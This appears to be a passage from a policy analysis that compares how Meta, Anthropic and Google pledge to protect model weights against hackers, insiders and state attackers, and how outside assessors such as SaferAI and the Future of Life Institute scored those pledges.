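Under the 2025 framework, Meta committed to whatever protection against hacking was feasible and practicable. That qualifier should have excused Meta from very little in this case, since companies already know how to defend against criminals and Microsoft had promised to stop most of them. The limit on access would also have helped by leaving fewer passwords worth stealing. Under the 2026 framework, Meta commits only to tighter access controls for a critical model. These would make a stolen password less useful, but Meta doesn't promise to patch its servers quickly or watch for intruders. If Meta had rated the same model high instead of critical, it would also be committed to "security protections".

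The second attacker is a researcher who works with the weights every day and decides to copy them.

Anthropic excluded this employee from its standard in version 2.2, so the employee could have stolen the model without Anthropic breaking its promise. But Anthropic also required a second person to approve access to the weights, and in version 3.4 it promises to maintain protections like this one. Version 3.4 therefore gives Anthropic a firmer duty to guard against this theft than version 2.2 did, even though it is less detailed.

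Google intends level 2+ to stop insiders. Its examples include background checks and a team that looks for insider threats, which might identify the researcher in time. But measures to prevent people from accessing weights on their own appear only at level 3, which Google doesn't recommend for this model.

In 2025 Meta limited how many people could access a critical-risk model, but promised only unspecified protections against exfiltration by those who had access. In 2026 it made two executives responsible for overseeing access, which includes asking why a researcher needs it. Meta still doesn't promise to require a second approval, record who copies the weights or limit how fast data can leave. It does promise baseline controls against "internal and external threat actors", but only for models it releases, so the promise doesn't cover an unreleased critical-risk model.

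The third attacker is a state intelligence service that spends a year and $10 million on the theft. It recruits an employee and finds a new flaw in software the company uses.

Meta's 2025 framework, read literally, made the broadest promise of the three because it didn't exclude any attacker. It committed Meta to every feasible and practicable protection, even against a state. But those protections might not have been enough, and Meta could have justified any missing defence by saying it cost too much. The 2026 framework doesn't exclude any attacker either, but for a critical model it commits Meta only to tighter access controls, which an attacker might bypass through a new software flaw.

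Anthropic and Google are clearer than Meta about what their pledges don't cover. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy didn't promise protection against states that targeted the company specifically. Version 3.4 recommends roughly SL4 to the industry for models that help well-resourced teams develop new weapons. This model has crossed a different threshold. Google recommends level 4 only for models that can automate AI research, and its level 2+ isn't designed to stop a well-resourced state.

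If a state stole the model from any of the three companies, the theft would therefore not prove that the company had broken a promise. It is partly reasonable for the companies not to promise more, since RAND expects SL4 to be costly and inconvenient. But they could have promised something narrower, such as being able to detect a theft before the whole file has left. At least one developer, G42, has promised more. It says that at the second of its four security levels, even a state-sponsored organisation should be "highly unlikely" to obtain the weights.

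### How outside assessors scored the pledges

Stelling and colleagues came closest to scoring weight security directly. They did the work for SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, and were still revising it in March 2026. They assessed Meta's original framework, Anthropic's version 2.2 and Google's version 3.0, all from 2025. One researcher scored the security criteria, and two others reviewed the results. A company got 0% for a subject it didn't mention and 100% for one it covered to the highest standard.

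Stelling and colleagues checked whether each company had said how secure a model must be at each level of risk. Meta and Google both scored 75% for describing this in words. Google also scored 50% for specifying it in numbers, because it referred to RAND's security levels, while Meta scored zero. Anthropic lost marks because it hadn't defined the security that ASL-4 models would need.

Meta's 75% score seems generous for a company that named no attackers. Stelling and colleagues support the score by quoting Meta's commitment to limit access to "a small number of experts". Meta removed that limit in April 2026, so its score on this point would probably be lower today.

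The ranking changes for the security measures themselves, with Anthropic at 40%, Google at 25% and Meta at 10%. Amazon scored highest of the twelve companies, at 74%, for almost three pages of detail that named particular encryption standards. xAI scored zero even though it had said which attackers it meant to stop, so companies earn points on this criterion for listing controls and not for having a clear goal.

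The Future of Life Institute has graded the companies three times since Meta published its 2025 framework. Its grades cover each safety framework as a whole, of which weight security is only a small part. For the 2026 index, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sent it to seven outside experts. Each expert graded the areas they knew about and decided how much each piece of evidence should count, and the institute averaged the results. It used similar methods for the July and December 2025 editions of its *AI Safety Index*.

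The July 2025 edition came with a more detailed scoring sheet, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). The sheet used the same type of criteria as Stelling and colleagues and combined the marks for words and numbers into one score for security goals.

| Assessment | What it graded | Meta text used | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
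| Future of Life Institute, scoring sheet, July 2025 | Security goals for each level of risk | 2025 | 43% | 63% | 38% |
| Stelling and colleagues, revised March 2026 | Measures against theft | 2025 | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | Whole framework | 2025 | C | D+ | D+ |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Whole framework | 2025 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Whole framework | 2026 | B- | C | C- |

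Only the July 2026 grades in the table reflect Meta's new text. The experts credited Meta for the provisions on loss of control that it added in April 2026.

Meta's grade rose after it removed the limit on access, and Anthropic's rose after it dropped its list of attackers. The experts criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta for retreating from pledges to pause, and one called this a "moving goalpost". But they also rewarded Meta for its threat analysis and Anthropic for its accountability arrangements, which seems to have counted for more than the criticism. So the higher grades are not evidence that either company now protects its weights better.

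The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess what companies invest in protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it. Its evidence on what they had promised was also limited. In a sheet on how companies reduce risk, prepared for the December 2025 edition, it described Meta's filters and staged releases but left out Meta's sentence on protecting weights. It described Anthropic's ASL-3 requirements, but objected that they were high-level outcomes without "actionable and measurable protocols".

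METR compared the companies' policies in December 2025, using Meta's 2025 text, but did not score them. Its summary table shows only whether each policy covers a subject, so Meta's single sentence on securing model weights counts the same as Amazon's three pages.

The rankings also depend on which documents an assessor reads. According to Semafor, SaferAI gave Google twice Meta's score in October 2024, but Meta had overtaken Google by July 2025. Between the two ratings, Meta published its framework and SaferAI stopped counting model cards and research papers, so the new method may explain part of the change. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% overall and Google 20%. They note that AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counted other evidence about safety, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%.

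SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. But a new rating of the frameworks would still be based on what companies write, and none of these assessors tested whether anyone could steal a model.

### Whether specific wording shows real security

The main objection to such rankings is that the detail in a company's policy does not show how good its security is, because writing a policy and defending a network are different skills.

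Stelling and colleagues largely accept this. They say they may have underrated companies that do more than they write down and overrated companies that don't keep their promises. Their example is xAI, which promised to share its evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card.

G42's 90% score for its security goals, the highest of the twelve companies, is another reason for caution. G42 scored so well partly because of its ambitious promise about state-sponsored thieves. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies behind the frontier may find such promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

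A company with good security may also write little about it, to avoid helping attackers or giving regulators more to enforce. Wording and practice can differ considerably. For example, an assessor who read only Anthropic's written standard would have missed its rule on second approvals. In April 2026, Meta made its pledge on access vaguer but published more about its security practices than it had before.

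Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose practices they think companies should document publicly. A low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. They accept that detailed promises expose a company to legal liability, but argue that frameworks are supposed to provide this kind of accountability. They add that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell a careful company that writes little from a careless one.

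This is a good argument for asking for specific promises, but the scores still don't measure security. Stelling and colleagues leave to future research whether companies that promise more also do more. Until then, Meta's 10% is good evidence that readers can't tell what Meta promised to do, but weak evidence about how hard its models are to steal.

Outsiders can't always check even a specific promise. If Meta promised that no more than fifty people could copy a critical model, outsiders couldn't count them. But an auditor, an investigator or an employee could, without first having to argue about what "heightened" means.

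Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but said Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Three months before the index came out, Meta had promised that its planned procedure for reporting breaches of the framework would protect employees from retaliation. Anthropic went further in version 2.2, promising not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

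Audits would depend less on anyone's courage, but few companies promise them. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic and OpenAI 25% each, and Meta and Google zero, for outside verification that their measures against theft are good enough. A company could have its security tested without revealing its defences by hiring outside experts to try to steal a decoy file the size of a real model and letting them publish how far they got.
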